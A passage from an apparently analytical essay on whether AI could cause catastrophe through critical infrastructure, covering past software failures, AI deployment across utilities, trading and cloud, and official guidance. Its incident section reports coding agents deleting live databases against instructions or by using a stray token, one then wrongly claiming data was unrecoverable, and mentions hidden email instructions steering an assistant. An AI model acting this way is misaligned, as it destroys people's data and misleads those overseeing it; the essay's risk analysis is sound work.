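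Still, limited capability is a poor safeguard when the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If research speeds up, this protection could disappear even if no utility changes its network.

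### Damage without a plan

Eisikovits compares AI with COVID-19 and the atomic bombs, neither of which has any judgment. The virus killed millions because it could copy itself and spread, and the bombs killed because people planned to use them. So the thing that does the damage in a catastrophe doesn't need to be able to plan. But a virus spreads by itself, whereas software usually affects only what people have connected it to. Official investigations of software failures give some idea of how much harm it can do within those limits.

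On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital was running new code on the servers that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. The software could place orders without anyone's approval, and Knight had to pay for whatever it bought. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight stopped using years before. On the server without the new code, the switch turned on the old function, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

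Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 orders, and lost over $460 million. Its staff were there the whole time. While trying to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those too. The trading ended when they stopped the system, and outside investors rescued the firm within days.

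In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, many firms' trading programs reacted to one another. The joint report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (2010) concentrates on a program that a fund manager used to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program could sell at any price, at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. High-speed traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

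The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point that day, with much of the fall happening within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier prices within about 20 minutes, and exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices. Some researchers dispute how much the selling program contributed, and US prosecutors later charged a trader with placing fake orders that day. The crash is therefore good evidence that fast programs can amplify a disturbance, but weaker evidence about the effect of any single program.

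MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, did much worse harm. It could repeatedly push the plane's nose down by tilting part of the tail, without the pilots' input. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor's reading was about 21 degrees too high, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019). The captain corrected the nose-down movements more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer. The plane crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

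In March 2019, MCAS acted on another false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model. Boeing changed the software so that it compares readings from two sensors and can't repeatedly override the pilots, and the United States let the model fly again in November 2020.

Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within seconds. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same plane, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. But Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

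CrowdStrike's software protects computers against hackers. On Windows, part of it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine, and it accepted certain updates automatically. On 19 July 2024, the company sent an update that made the software look for 21 inputs when it had only 20, according to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis (2024). The software tried to read the missing input from memory outside the input data, and the computers crashed.

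CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows. Many were at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Withdrawing the update didn't fix computers that had already crashed, so technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. About 99% were working again after ten days.

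### An alarm that stayed silent

Software can also do harm by failing to act. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working shortly after two in the afternoon. The software could not open a circuit breaker or change anything else on the grid. It was there to warn the operators, who didn't know that it had stopped.

Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The operators still thought the grid was in good condition, and they discounted phone calls suggesting otherwise. Just before 4:06, another important line disconnected, and the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes. Roughly 50 million people lost power, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report (2004). Parts of the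 United States had no power for four days. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City alone.

For an hour and a half, people had time to act but didn't know they needed to. In the last seven minutes, events moved too fast for anyone to keep up. By then, automatic relays were disconnecting lines and power stations to protect them from damage, and each disconnection pushed more load onto the rest of the grid. The relays worked as designed, and because they saved the equipment, operators could restore power within days.

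FirstEnergy's alarm software was below the advice-only level of access, because it made no recommendations. Limiting AI to advising operators would therefore not make it harmless. Operators who depend on a system to alert them to problems may do nothing when it fails, and AI that filters alarms or summarises the state of a grid could fail in the same way.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain accidents like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that two properties make serious accidents almost unavoidable in some systems, however careful the staff are. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another so quickly and with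 so little slack that people can't pause the process to work out what is wrong.

The hilltop water tank is loosely coupled. If the pump stops, the tank still holds hours of supply, so an operator has time to drive out and check the pump. A power grid has almost no such reserve.

Tight coupling, the software's authority to act, its speed, and the number of identical copies all contributed to the five failures.

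| Failure | Could the software act alone? | Was it too fast for people to correct? | Was the system tightly coupled? | Did many identical copies matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Yes | Yes, because staff couldn't find the cause in time | Yes, each trade was binding within moments | No, the fault began on one server |
| Flash Crash | Yes | Yes | Yes, programs reacted to one another's trades | No, different programs reacted in similar ways |
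| 737 MAX | Yes | On two flights, but an earlier crew coped | Yes, a plane can't pause in the air | Yes, every plane had the same design |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Yes | Yes, the crash followed the update at once | Yes, millions of computers |
| 2003 blackout | The alarm software couldn't, but the relays could | Only in the last minutes | Yes | No |

In all four failures where software did the damage directly, the software had the authority to act and did not need to understand what it was doing.

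Having many copies of a flawed system mostly affects how far the damage spreads, and the copies fail together only if they share a trigger. Hundreds of 737 MAX aircraft had the same flaw, but it was dangerous only on a plane with a bad sensor, so the crashes happened one at a time. CrowdStrike's update was a common-cause failure because the company sent the trigger to all its customers within minutes.

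Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, dispute Perrow's theory. They argue that training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting mistakes can keep even complex, tightly coupled systems safe for long periods. Several of the failures above also look like avoidable carelessness. Someone could have checked the eighth server, and Boeing could have used both sensors from the start. Perrow's category of system accidents excludes failures caused mainly by one bad component, so his theory fits the Flash Crash and the blackout better than it fits the 737 MAX.

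The theory still gives a reason to worry about AI, even if the AI has no goals and can't plan. A machine-learning system in a control room adds interactions that its engineers can't list in advance. The utility is also tempted to run equipment with less slack, since utilities usually buy these systems for efficiency.

### Why none of them became a catastrophe

A defender of Eisikovits could accept all this and still reply that people stopped and repaired every one of these failures. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, while COVID-19, by Eisikovits's figure, killed about 20,000 times as many. Knight's investors lost a great deal of money, but the stock exchanges opened the next morning. Badly tested software has had real authority over money, aircraft and computers for decades without causing a catastrophe.

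In each case, the software could damage only what it could reach. Knight's router could trade shares but couldn't affect a power station. Help also came from outside the failing system, such as from an exchange that could pause trading, regulators who could ground aircraft, or technicians who could repair computers by hand. Technicians could delete CrowdStrike's faulty file without resistance, whereas an AI system with a goal of its own might have hidden from them.

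So judgment may matter less for starting the damage than for keeping it going. An accident would become a catastrophe only if the damage spread faster than people could repair it, or if the initial damage was beyond repair.

Nuclear war is the obvious example of large-scale damage that a system without broad judgment could help cause. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false and reported it as a malfunction. The system could not plan and had no authority to launch anything. Nobody knows whether Petrov's superiors would have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack, but his judgment made people safer, and it would be hard to argue that the software's lack of judgment did.

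The sceptic's record is more reassuring for electricity, water and communications, because people have restored these services many times. But those people could still run the services without the software that had failed, and the utility that had gone through all six stages of delegation would have few such people left.

### When people supply the plan

Even if AI couldn't plan at all, a hostile person could choose the target, decide when to strike and respond to defenders, while the software supplied the speed and reach. Unlike an accident, this person would also adapt when people started repairing the damage. Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI assumes that the AI system itself plans and understands what power would let it do, but it is enough for the people and machines to have these abilities between them. The paper clip story would work just as well if the system were brilliant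 at production but unable to plan, and its owner wanted to rule the world.

Stuxnet, a computer worm, shows on a small scale that software can do physical damage without broad judgment of its own. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no direct internet connection, probably on a USB drive. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. The worm could do only one job on one kind of equipment, and people had chosen the goal, studied the plant and worked out the steps.

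Stuxnet also shows the argument's limits. It probably took states years of work, its effect was local, and Iran replaced the centrifuges. A few conspirators can direct only so many operations at once, and they have to communicate, recruit and pay people, which gives police and intelligence agencies a chance to catch them. Very few people want to kill millions. More capable AI would weaken some of these limits because an attack would need fewer skilled people. In the intrusion at the Mexican water utility, the AI had already done most of the technical work.

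Eisikovits could object that people would be causing this catastrophe, with AI as their weapon. That is a fair description, and a reason to control people as well as software. But the essay's standard for catastrophe is Hiroshima, where people used a weapon, so it can't easily exclude this case. If people can supply the plan, the claim that AI can't make one doesn't show that AI couldn't do this much damage.

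The judgment premise is still useful against Eisikovits's scenario, in which an AI system decides by itself to seize what it needs and keeps it despite human resistance. METR's results suggest that AI in late 2026 can plan many of the steps but still lacks the reliability and open-ended judgment to succeed, though that gap is narrowing. The premise doesn't cover accidents or deliberate misuse, where safety depends on what the software controls and whether people can stop it and repair the damage in time.

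## How much control AI has over infrastructure today

Software that controls the right equipment can do a lot of damage without having any judgment, so Eisikovits's premise about access matters even if AI still plans badly. The premise is hard to check because "AI" can mean conventional automation, machine-learning models or agents built on language models.

Official definitions of AI don't separate simple statistical methods from agents that can operate equipment. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, uses the definition in American law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Even linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of data points, can count as machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence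 and Machine Learning* (2025) lists it among the techniques power companies use, for example to forecast demand from the temperature and the time of day. A utility could truthfully say that it uses AI to manage its grid whether it used linear regression to forecast demand or let an agent open circuit breakers.

### Automation already acts alone on the grid

People are too slow to balance supply and demand on a power grid by hand. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, manages about 90% of the state's electric load and about 1,250 generating units. Roughly every five minutes, its dispatch software calculates the cheapest safe combination of output and sends each unit a new target. Between those runs, another program corrects small imbalances every few seconds. Operators supervise the software and can intervene, but they don't approve each target.

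Some equipment acts with even less human attention. EPB, the city-owned utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, has more than a thousand automatic switches on its local lines. When a tree falls on a line, the switches find the damaged stretch, cut it off and reroute power around it, often before anyone in the control room has looked at a screen.

All this is conventional automation, and it doesn't count against Eisikovits. But it gives any AI that feeds the dispatch software a way to affect the power stations. Suppose a machine-learning model forecasts demand of 70,000 megawatts for the next few minutes, and the true figure is 71,500. The model only has permission to advise, but the dispatch software always acts on its forecasts, so it orders 1,500 megawatts too little. Operators don't approve individual orders, so the mistake goes through without human approval.

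A wrong forecast usually only costs money and does not cause a blackout, because grid operators keep spare generation ready and a shortage shows up within seconds as a fall in the grid's frequency. It would be more dangerous if the model that made the forecast also told operators how much spare generation they needed.

### What AI does in grid control rooms

In its August 2025 review, ERCOT listed two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how much energy the state's batteries will hold and how much electricity large flexible customers will use. Operators need the battery forecast because a battery that runs down at six in the evening can't supply the power they are counting on at eight. The other tool looks for unusual price spikes in the electricity market. Both tools are only advisory.

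ERCOT was more cautious about language models. It thought they could serve as supporting tools under expert oversight, interpreting operators' questions and giving guidance during extreme weather. But it listed several weaknesses, including too little training on power engineering and a poor grasp of physical limits. It also noted that engineers hesitate to trust a recommendation when they can't see how a model reached it.

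The same review anticipates more automation, including better "real-time control". It describes how reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, could balance renewable and conventional power in real time. ERCOT doesn't list this among its current uses of AI.

Genie, a generative AI program for California's grid operator, only gives advice and can't switch off a power line. It reads and summarises reports of equipment that is out of service, which could save a lot of time for engineers who had been searching the reports by hand. In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California was set to become the first American state to manage power outages with AI, but these "outages" are mostly planned maintenance.

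Research at the American national laboratories is ahead of what control rooms use in practice. In 2024, a team at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory proposed eGridGPT, a system in which a language model suggests an action, a simulated copy of the grid tests it, and a human operator decides whether to take it. The simulation would catch some bad suggestions, but only if it matched the real grid, including any line a crew had disconnected an hour earlier.

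Stewart and colleagues argue that the level of automation should depend on the consequences of failure. An AI system that writes customers' energy reports can run with little supervision. One that decides when to disconnect a power line to protect it may need a conventional back-up and a way for people to take over. They also worry about a loss of skill like the one at the invented water utility. As customers' choices and data centres' changing loads become too complex for people to follow, the industry could condition its staff not to understand the power system that AI depends on.

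Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that by October 2026 utilities were using AI for jobs such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results, and results nobody could audit, were holding back wider use. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that organisations will be slow to adopt AI where errors have serious consequences and are hard to find.

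It fits less well with Pendleton and colleagues' view that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid. But both could be true, because a grid can depend on a system that doesn't control any of it. If operators schedule power stations around an AI forecast and no longer have staff who can forecast without it, losing it would hurt them badly, as losing the alarm software hurt FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

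### Batteries and electric cars

AI has more autonomy at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder software decides when a large battery should charge or discharge and what price to offer in the market. Tesla says the software uses machine learning to forecast and has run the 150-megawatt Hornsdale battery in South Australia. Prices there change every five minutes, so the owner would lose most of the benefit if a person had to approve each offer. The owner sets limits and watches the results, so the software acts under supervision.

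The British company Octopus Energy does something similar with its customers' cars. Drivers set the time their car must be ready, and Octopus's Kraken software schedules the charging, usually overnight when electricity is cheap and clean. The software combines forecasts with ordinary optimisation. Neither Autobidder nor Kraken needs a language model for this.

Many small devices acting together may be able to threaten a national grid, although a single battery is too small to do so. If software started charging 300,000 cars at the same moment, at 7 kilowatts each, demand would jump by 2,100 megawatts. The largest sudden loss of supply that Britain's grid operator routinely prepares for is about 1,800 megawatts. British chargers start after a random delay, partly to prevent such jumps. The delay works whether the cause is a faulty model, a hacker or an engineer's mistake.

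This is the clearest case in the electricity sector of machine learning with autonomous access to equipment. It resulted from thousands of small decisions by battery owners and drivers, and an inspector who looked only at the national control room would miss it.

### Grids in China, Britain and France

State Grid, which supplies electricity to more than a billion people in China, released a large AI model called Guangming in December 2024. The company presented it as a model for the whole power industry, with uses in planning, maintenance, grid operation and customer service. That range probably makes State Grid one of the most ambitious adopters of language models among the world's grid operators. But a company's announcement is better evidence of what it wants than of what it has connected. "Grid operation" could describe an assistant that only drafts switching plans for a dispatcher, or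 an agent that carries them out.

Britain's grid operator uses AI for a narrower task, in a clearly advisory role. It works with Open Climate Fix, a nonprofit whose machine-learning model uses satellite images of clouds to predict solar output over the next few hours. Better forecasts let the operator keep fewer gas power stations running in case solar output drops.

The French transmission company RTE has explored giving software full control of a power grid, though only in simulation. It has run competitions in which programs keep a simulated grid working by switching lines and redirecting power as the weather changes and equipment fails. Researchers call these programs "agents", a standard term in reinforcement learning, but readers could easily take "AI agents" to mean something much more general. The programs have no connection to language models and can't do unrelated tasks such as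 writing an email.

### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with widely accepted standards. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that they must report twice a year and say whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI.

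The commission worried about a "growing dependency" on systems that can produce false information, suffer cyberattacks, or fail in conditions they weren't built for. An official at the state's Department of Public Service called AI in critical infrastructure a threat that hadn't existed a few years earlier.

The uses that were already public sound modest. New York utilities have models that predict power cuts and electricity use. The New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone images of trees near its lines. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find room on the network for large new customers. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. Going by these descriptions, people still decide what to do about a weak transformer or an overgrown tree.

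The audit is a good idea because it replaces guesses with a list. Asking for the type of model is also useful because it distinguishes a regression from a chatbot. But the type of model doesn't determine its access. A simple forecasting model may feed a dispatch program that acts on the forecast immediately, while a powerful language model may only answer questions about bills. The audit will show how much access AI systems have only if utilities also record which settings each system can change and whether a person has to approve the change first.

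Another difficulty is that the commission's definition covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of human-defined objectives. Read literally, this includes the controller at the hilltop tank, which decides when to run the pump. The fuller definition in federal law also requires the system to turn what it perceives into a model and reason from that model, which would exclude the controller. A utility that read the definition broadly could count thousands of thermostats as AI, making its one risky agent hard to spot.

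### Nuclear plants and air traffic control

Nuclear plants show how much automation can exist without AI. If the pressure or temperature in a reactor crosses a limit, its protection system shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator. Engineers keep this system simple and separate from the plant's other computers.

CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California, reported in 2025 that Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear power station, was using generative AI from a start-up called Atomic Canyon to search its enormous collection of technical documents. The software runs on computers at the site, and workers use it to find procedures and regulations. It has no part in running the reactor. It could still do harm by giving a maintenance worker an outdated procedure, but the worker or the plant's usual checks could catch the mistake before it affected the equipment.

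Air traffic control in the United States uses AI on a much larger scale. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced a system called SMART in September 2026, and two months later it covered all 22 centres that handle planes between airports, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). SMART, which cost $875 million, combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where problems will occur.

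The FAA's SMART AI system only gives advice, which passes through several groups of people before pilots receive instructions. According to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), a team near Washington analyses the data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers around the country. The controllers consider the recommendations and give the pilots their instructions.

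A communications failure stopped airline flights on 13 November, and people immediately asked whether SMART was responsible. Officials and Air Space Intelligence, the company that built SMART, said there was no connection. The company has an interest in saying so, but the denial is plausible because SMART sends suggestions to an office and can't switch off the controllers' communications. The suspicion also shows how easily people blame AI for a failure that coincides with its introduction.

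A month earlier, House Democrats had raised a better objection in a letter asking for an official audit. They said that aviation safety workers had apparently had little say in SMART's development and received limited training. They feared that the system might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or generate false safety-critical information. These are problems with advice, which controllers can refuse. But if SMART recommends the same bad route to every centre on a stormy afternoon, an untrained controller may not know to refuse it. Ortutay and Funk add that the system isn't set up to put AI in charge of flight control, "at least not yet".

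### Telecoms, water and trading

Mobile network operators are closer to letting language models act. They have used conventional automation and machine learning for years, for example to save electricity by putting parts of a mast to sleep at night. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced RAN Guardian, an agent built on Google's Gemini models to monitor the part of the network that connects phones to masts. If a concert is about to overload a mast, the agent is meant to detect the problem and correct it, for example by changing the network's configuration.

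This would be a language-model agent acting on critical infrastructure under human supervision. But the announcement only describes what the companies designed the agent to do. A record of what it has changed and how often engineers overruled it would be much better evidence. A wrong setting at one mast means dropped calls near a stadium, but the same setting across a country could stop people from calling an ambulance.

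The word "agent" causes the same confusion in water systems as it does in RTE's competitions. South Bend, Indiana, fitted its sewers with sensors and automatic valves to stop them overflowing into the river after heavy rain. Engineers described the control software as a set of agents that trade with one another for space in the pipes. The city cut its overflows by roughly 70% without using a language model, and the software does nothing except manage sewage.

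Machine learning is also used to treat drinking water. At a plant in Hwaseong run by K-water, South Korea's state water company, AI helps decide how much chemical to add to make dirt clump together and settle. The World Economic Forum included the plant in its list of the most digitally advanced industrial sites. The model's decisions go to the equipment while staff monitor the process. Raw water quality changes with every storm, and a model trained on data from years of storms may well set the dose better than a tired operator. But if the model chose the wrong dose and later tests missed the error, badly treated water could reach people's taps.

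Software has had more freedom in trading, and for longer, than in any other sector, as the Flash Crash of 2010 showed. Much of this software is conventional automation, but exchanges themselves now use machine learning. In 2023, American regulators approved a type of share order at Nasdaq that uses reinforcement learning. The order waits briefly before it can trade, to protect patient investors from faster ones, and the model keeps adjusting the length of the wait for each share without human approval. The model can change only this wait, which is measured in thousandths of a second and kept within fixed limits. Such autonomous access is hard to abuse because, although the model acts thousands of times a day, the worst it can do is time a trade slightly badly.

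### How Google's cooling system got control

The best-documented case of a machine-learning model going from recommending changes to making them comes from Google's data centres. In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind built a model that recommended settings for pumps, fans and other cooling equipment, which operators then applied themselves. The operators found this took too much effort, so in 2018 DeepMind and Google let the system make the changes directly, as *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes.

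Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards the combinations that would break the safety rules and sends the best remaining ones to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again. Operators can take back control at any time, and the system hands over to conventional automation if it is too uncertain. Over its first months, the energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30%.

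The invented water utility went through this same sequence for the same reason. Google's operators were tired of entering settings by hand and the recommendations were good, though nobody there wanted to give a machine control of the building.

Google's system also shows how to give a model this kind of control well. The model works within limits it can't change, another system checks its orders, and Google kept a working alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably use it as an example of the controls they recommend. It is awkward for Eisikovits's premise, though, because a model had autonomous access to industrial equipment five years before the essay. A single data centre is a small part of a country's infrastructure, but without the word "sufficient", the premise was already false of machine learning in general.

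### Agents that deleted data

Language-model agents have the most access in software development and cloud computing, where companies let them write code, run commands and change live systems, and where several agents have done damage.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction withdrew the agent's permission to change the database, but the agent still had access to it. A separate development database would have prevented the deletion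 whether or not the agent followed instructions.

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, described a similar loss. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live data and backups. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The hosting company, Railway, later restored the data.

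The incident closest to critical infrastructure happened at Amazon Web Services, which runs computers for a large share of the world's companies and governments. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and a service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in part of China.

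Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. The permissions were certainly a mistake, but so was the agent's decision. A careful engineer with the same permissions would probably not have deleted everything to fix a small problem. Avoiding either mistake would have prevented the outage. Amazon's explanation is itself worrying, because it means that the agent had more access than anyone had intended.

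AI agents have deleted live data and interrupted a cloud service. None of these three incidents endangered anyone, and people repaired the damage within hours or days. Conventional automation has done far worse in the same sector. In October 2025, two parts of an Amazon program that manages internet addresses interfered with each other and left a key database service without an address. The failure disrupted banks, messaging apps and many other services around the world for much of a day. An AI agent with permission to edit the same addresses could presumably cause an equally large failure, even by accident.

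### Access that nobody counted

An agent at PocketOS could delete the company's live data because of a forgotten token, though nobody had decided to give it that access. Utilities can acquire AI in ways that make such unintended access likely. Stewart and colleagues write that a utility can build an AI system itself, buy a product that already contains one, or install devices that run AI themselves, such as smart meters. Large utilities can test several tools before choosing. Smaller ones tend to buy finished products and rely on outside companies to run them, and they often can't persuade a supplier to change a product that doesn't suit them.

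Suppliers are rushing to add AI to their products. A utility could buy scheduling software in 2022, give it permission to change pump settings, and receive an update in 2026 that adds a language model. The software's permission would stay the same, so no engineer would be asked to approve the change. Stewart and colleagues also point out that some of these suppliers won't last long, which could leave a utility with a model that nobody maintains.

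An AI system can also reach infrastructure from the office, as with the email assistant that could open its engineer's remote session to the pumping station. If the engineer's files include a supplier's manual with a maintenance password that nobody changed, the assistant may also be able to change the pump's settings. It might do so because a task went wrong, as at PocketOS, or because a criminal hid instructions in an email that the assistant read.

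A rural example illustrates how quickly an AI system's connections can multiply. Dairyland Power Cooperative in Wisconsin launched a private generative AI system called VoltWrite in 2025 and now offers it to other electric cooperatives. Stewart and colleagues describe field inspectors wearing augmented-reality glasses linked to VoltWrite and to Microsoft Teams, the office messaging program. Keeping the model private avoids some of the risks of a public chatbot, but a system that started with documents is now connected to glasses, messages and several companies' staff. Nothing suggests that VoltWrite can reach a circuit breaker, but each cooperative would have to check its own network to be sure.

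Few utilities may be able to carry out that check after something has gone wrong. One expert told Wilden that most would be unable to work out what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken and why. This is one person's judgment, but it is plausible. For example, an operator might arrive in the morning and find that the tank's threshold was lowered at three o'clock. The log lists the change under the engineer's account, but it doesn't show whether the engineer or the assistant made it, which email the assistant had just read, or what the assistant was trying to achieve.

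A lack of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If AI had caused one small fault at each of five utilities, and each utility had a 20% chance of tracing its fault to AI, there would be a 33% chance that none of them would. New York's audit could also miss AI systems. A utility can list the systems it bought as AI, but it may not know about a model that arrived in an update or an assistant that an engineer installed on a laptop.

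### Whether the 2023 premise still holds

The typical levels in the table below are judgments based on known deployments, because nobody has counted all the AI systems in any of these sectors. They cover machine learning and language models but not conventional automation.

| Sector | Typical level | Furthest documented case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Advice only | Machine-learning software charges, discharges and trades a large battery under supervision | Tesla |
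| Water | Advice only | A machine-learning model sets chemical doses under supervision | World Economic Forum |
| Nuclear plants | Advice only | A language model searches technical documents | CalMatters |
| Telecoms | Advice, or supervised control of a few settings | A language-model agent designed to correct faults in a mobile network | Deutsche Telekom |
| Air traffic | Advice only | SMART sends recommendations to all 22 en route centres | Ortutay and Funk; Ryan |
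| Trading | Action under supervision | A machine-learning model adjusts the timing of orders within fixed limits | Nasdaq |
| Cloud operations | Action after approval or under supervision | A language-model agent deleted a live environment and caused a 13-hour outage | Financial Times |

The claim that AI has no autonomous access to any critical infrastructure is false, and it was already false in 2023. Machine-learning models control batteries, water treatment, share orders and cooling equipment without human approval. But these models are narrow. The water-treatment model at Hwaseong can add too much chemical, but it has no concept of a city and can't plan to poison one.

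If the premise that AI systems lack access to critical infrastructure is about agents, which can plan, it is more accurate for physical equipment than for computer systems. Agents can already change or delete live cloud systems, and at least one telecoms company has designed an agent to adjust its network. In the power, water, nuclear and air traffic deployments above, language models read, summarise and recommend. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate similarly described language models as being mostly on business networks, with predictive models closer to the equipment.

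Eisikovits wrote that AI lacks access to "sufficient parts" of critical infrastructure. That still looks right in late 2026 for access that people have granted on purpose, since none of these deployments gives one AI system control over a whole country's power or water. The claim is much weaker for inherited access, because utilities may not know what their AI systems can reach. It is weaker still for taken access, as Booz Allen's laboratory tests showed.

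## Whether rules and human approval limit what AI may do

Most of the AI in use in power, water and air traffic control only gives advice. It could stay that way because rules forbid anything more, or because people check the advice before acting on it. Rules limit what AI is permitted to do, so they give less protection against access that an AI system has inherited or taken.

### What governments advise

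The most detailed official advice on AI near physical equipment is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance from agencies in seven countries that also numbers the layers of a control system. It is advisory, so the law does not require utilities to follow it.

The agencies wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, partly because the models can make up plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety, such as whether a dam or a chemical dosing system could hurt someone. They don't explain exactly which decisions count. For example, whether to run a water pump at night is a decision about cost, but it becomes a safety decision if there is a fire and firefighters need water from the hydrants.

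The agencies hold people responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They warn that when AI acts directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

The agencies also prefer networks that send data out to the AI system without giving it a persistent connection back in. This would keep the night-pumping software at the advice-only level. If a utility does connect AI to its equipment, the agencies want it to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be to trigger that switch. They also want staff to learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses.

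Some of the advice would help with AI access that nobody has counted. Under that advice, utilities would make suppliers disclose the AI in their products and let operators switch it off. Utilities would also log each AI system's decisions under its own identity, so if an email assistant lowered the tank's threshold, the log would show the assistant's name instead of the engineer's.

All this leaves a lot to the utility's judgment. In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) advises operators to use AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. But the utility makes that assessment itself, and it saves money on electricity if it uses AI.

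On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it had written with agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. This guidance, too, is advisory.

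A person should approve any high-impact action, and the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges. When it is uncertain, it should stop and ask.

In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives an agent permission to write to almost any file so it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Least privilege would have protected the logs without requiring human approval.

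The agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks, but they observe at the start of the document that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities". Either many operators already go further than the agencies recommend, or operators and agencies disagree about which tasks are low-risk.

The agencies also recommend giving an agent more access and autonomy in phases, as people learn its limits. This is sensible engineering, and much the same as Narayanan and Kapoor's proving ground. It also resembles how the invented water utility handed over control in stages. The main difference is that the agencies want organisations to keep evaluating the agent and to take access away after failures, which is hard for a utility that no longer has the staff to do the work.

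### Binding standards for the power grid

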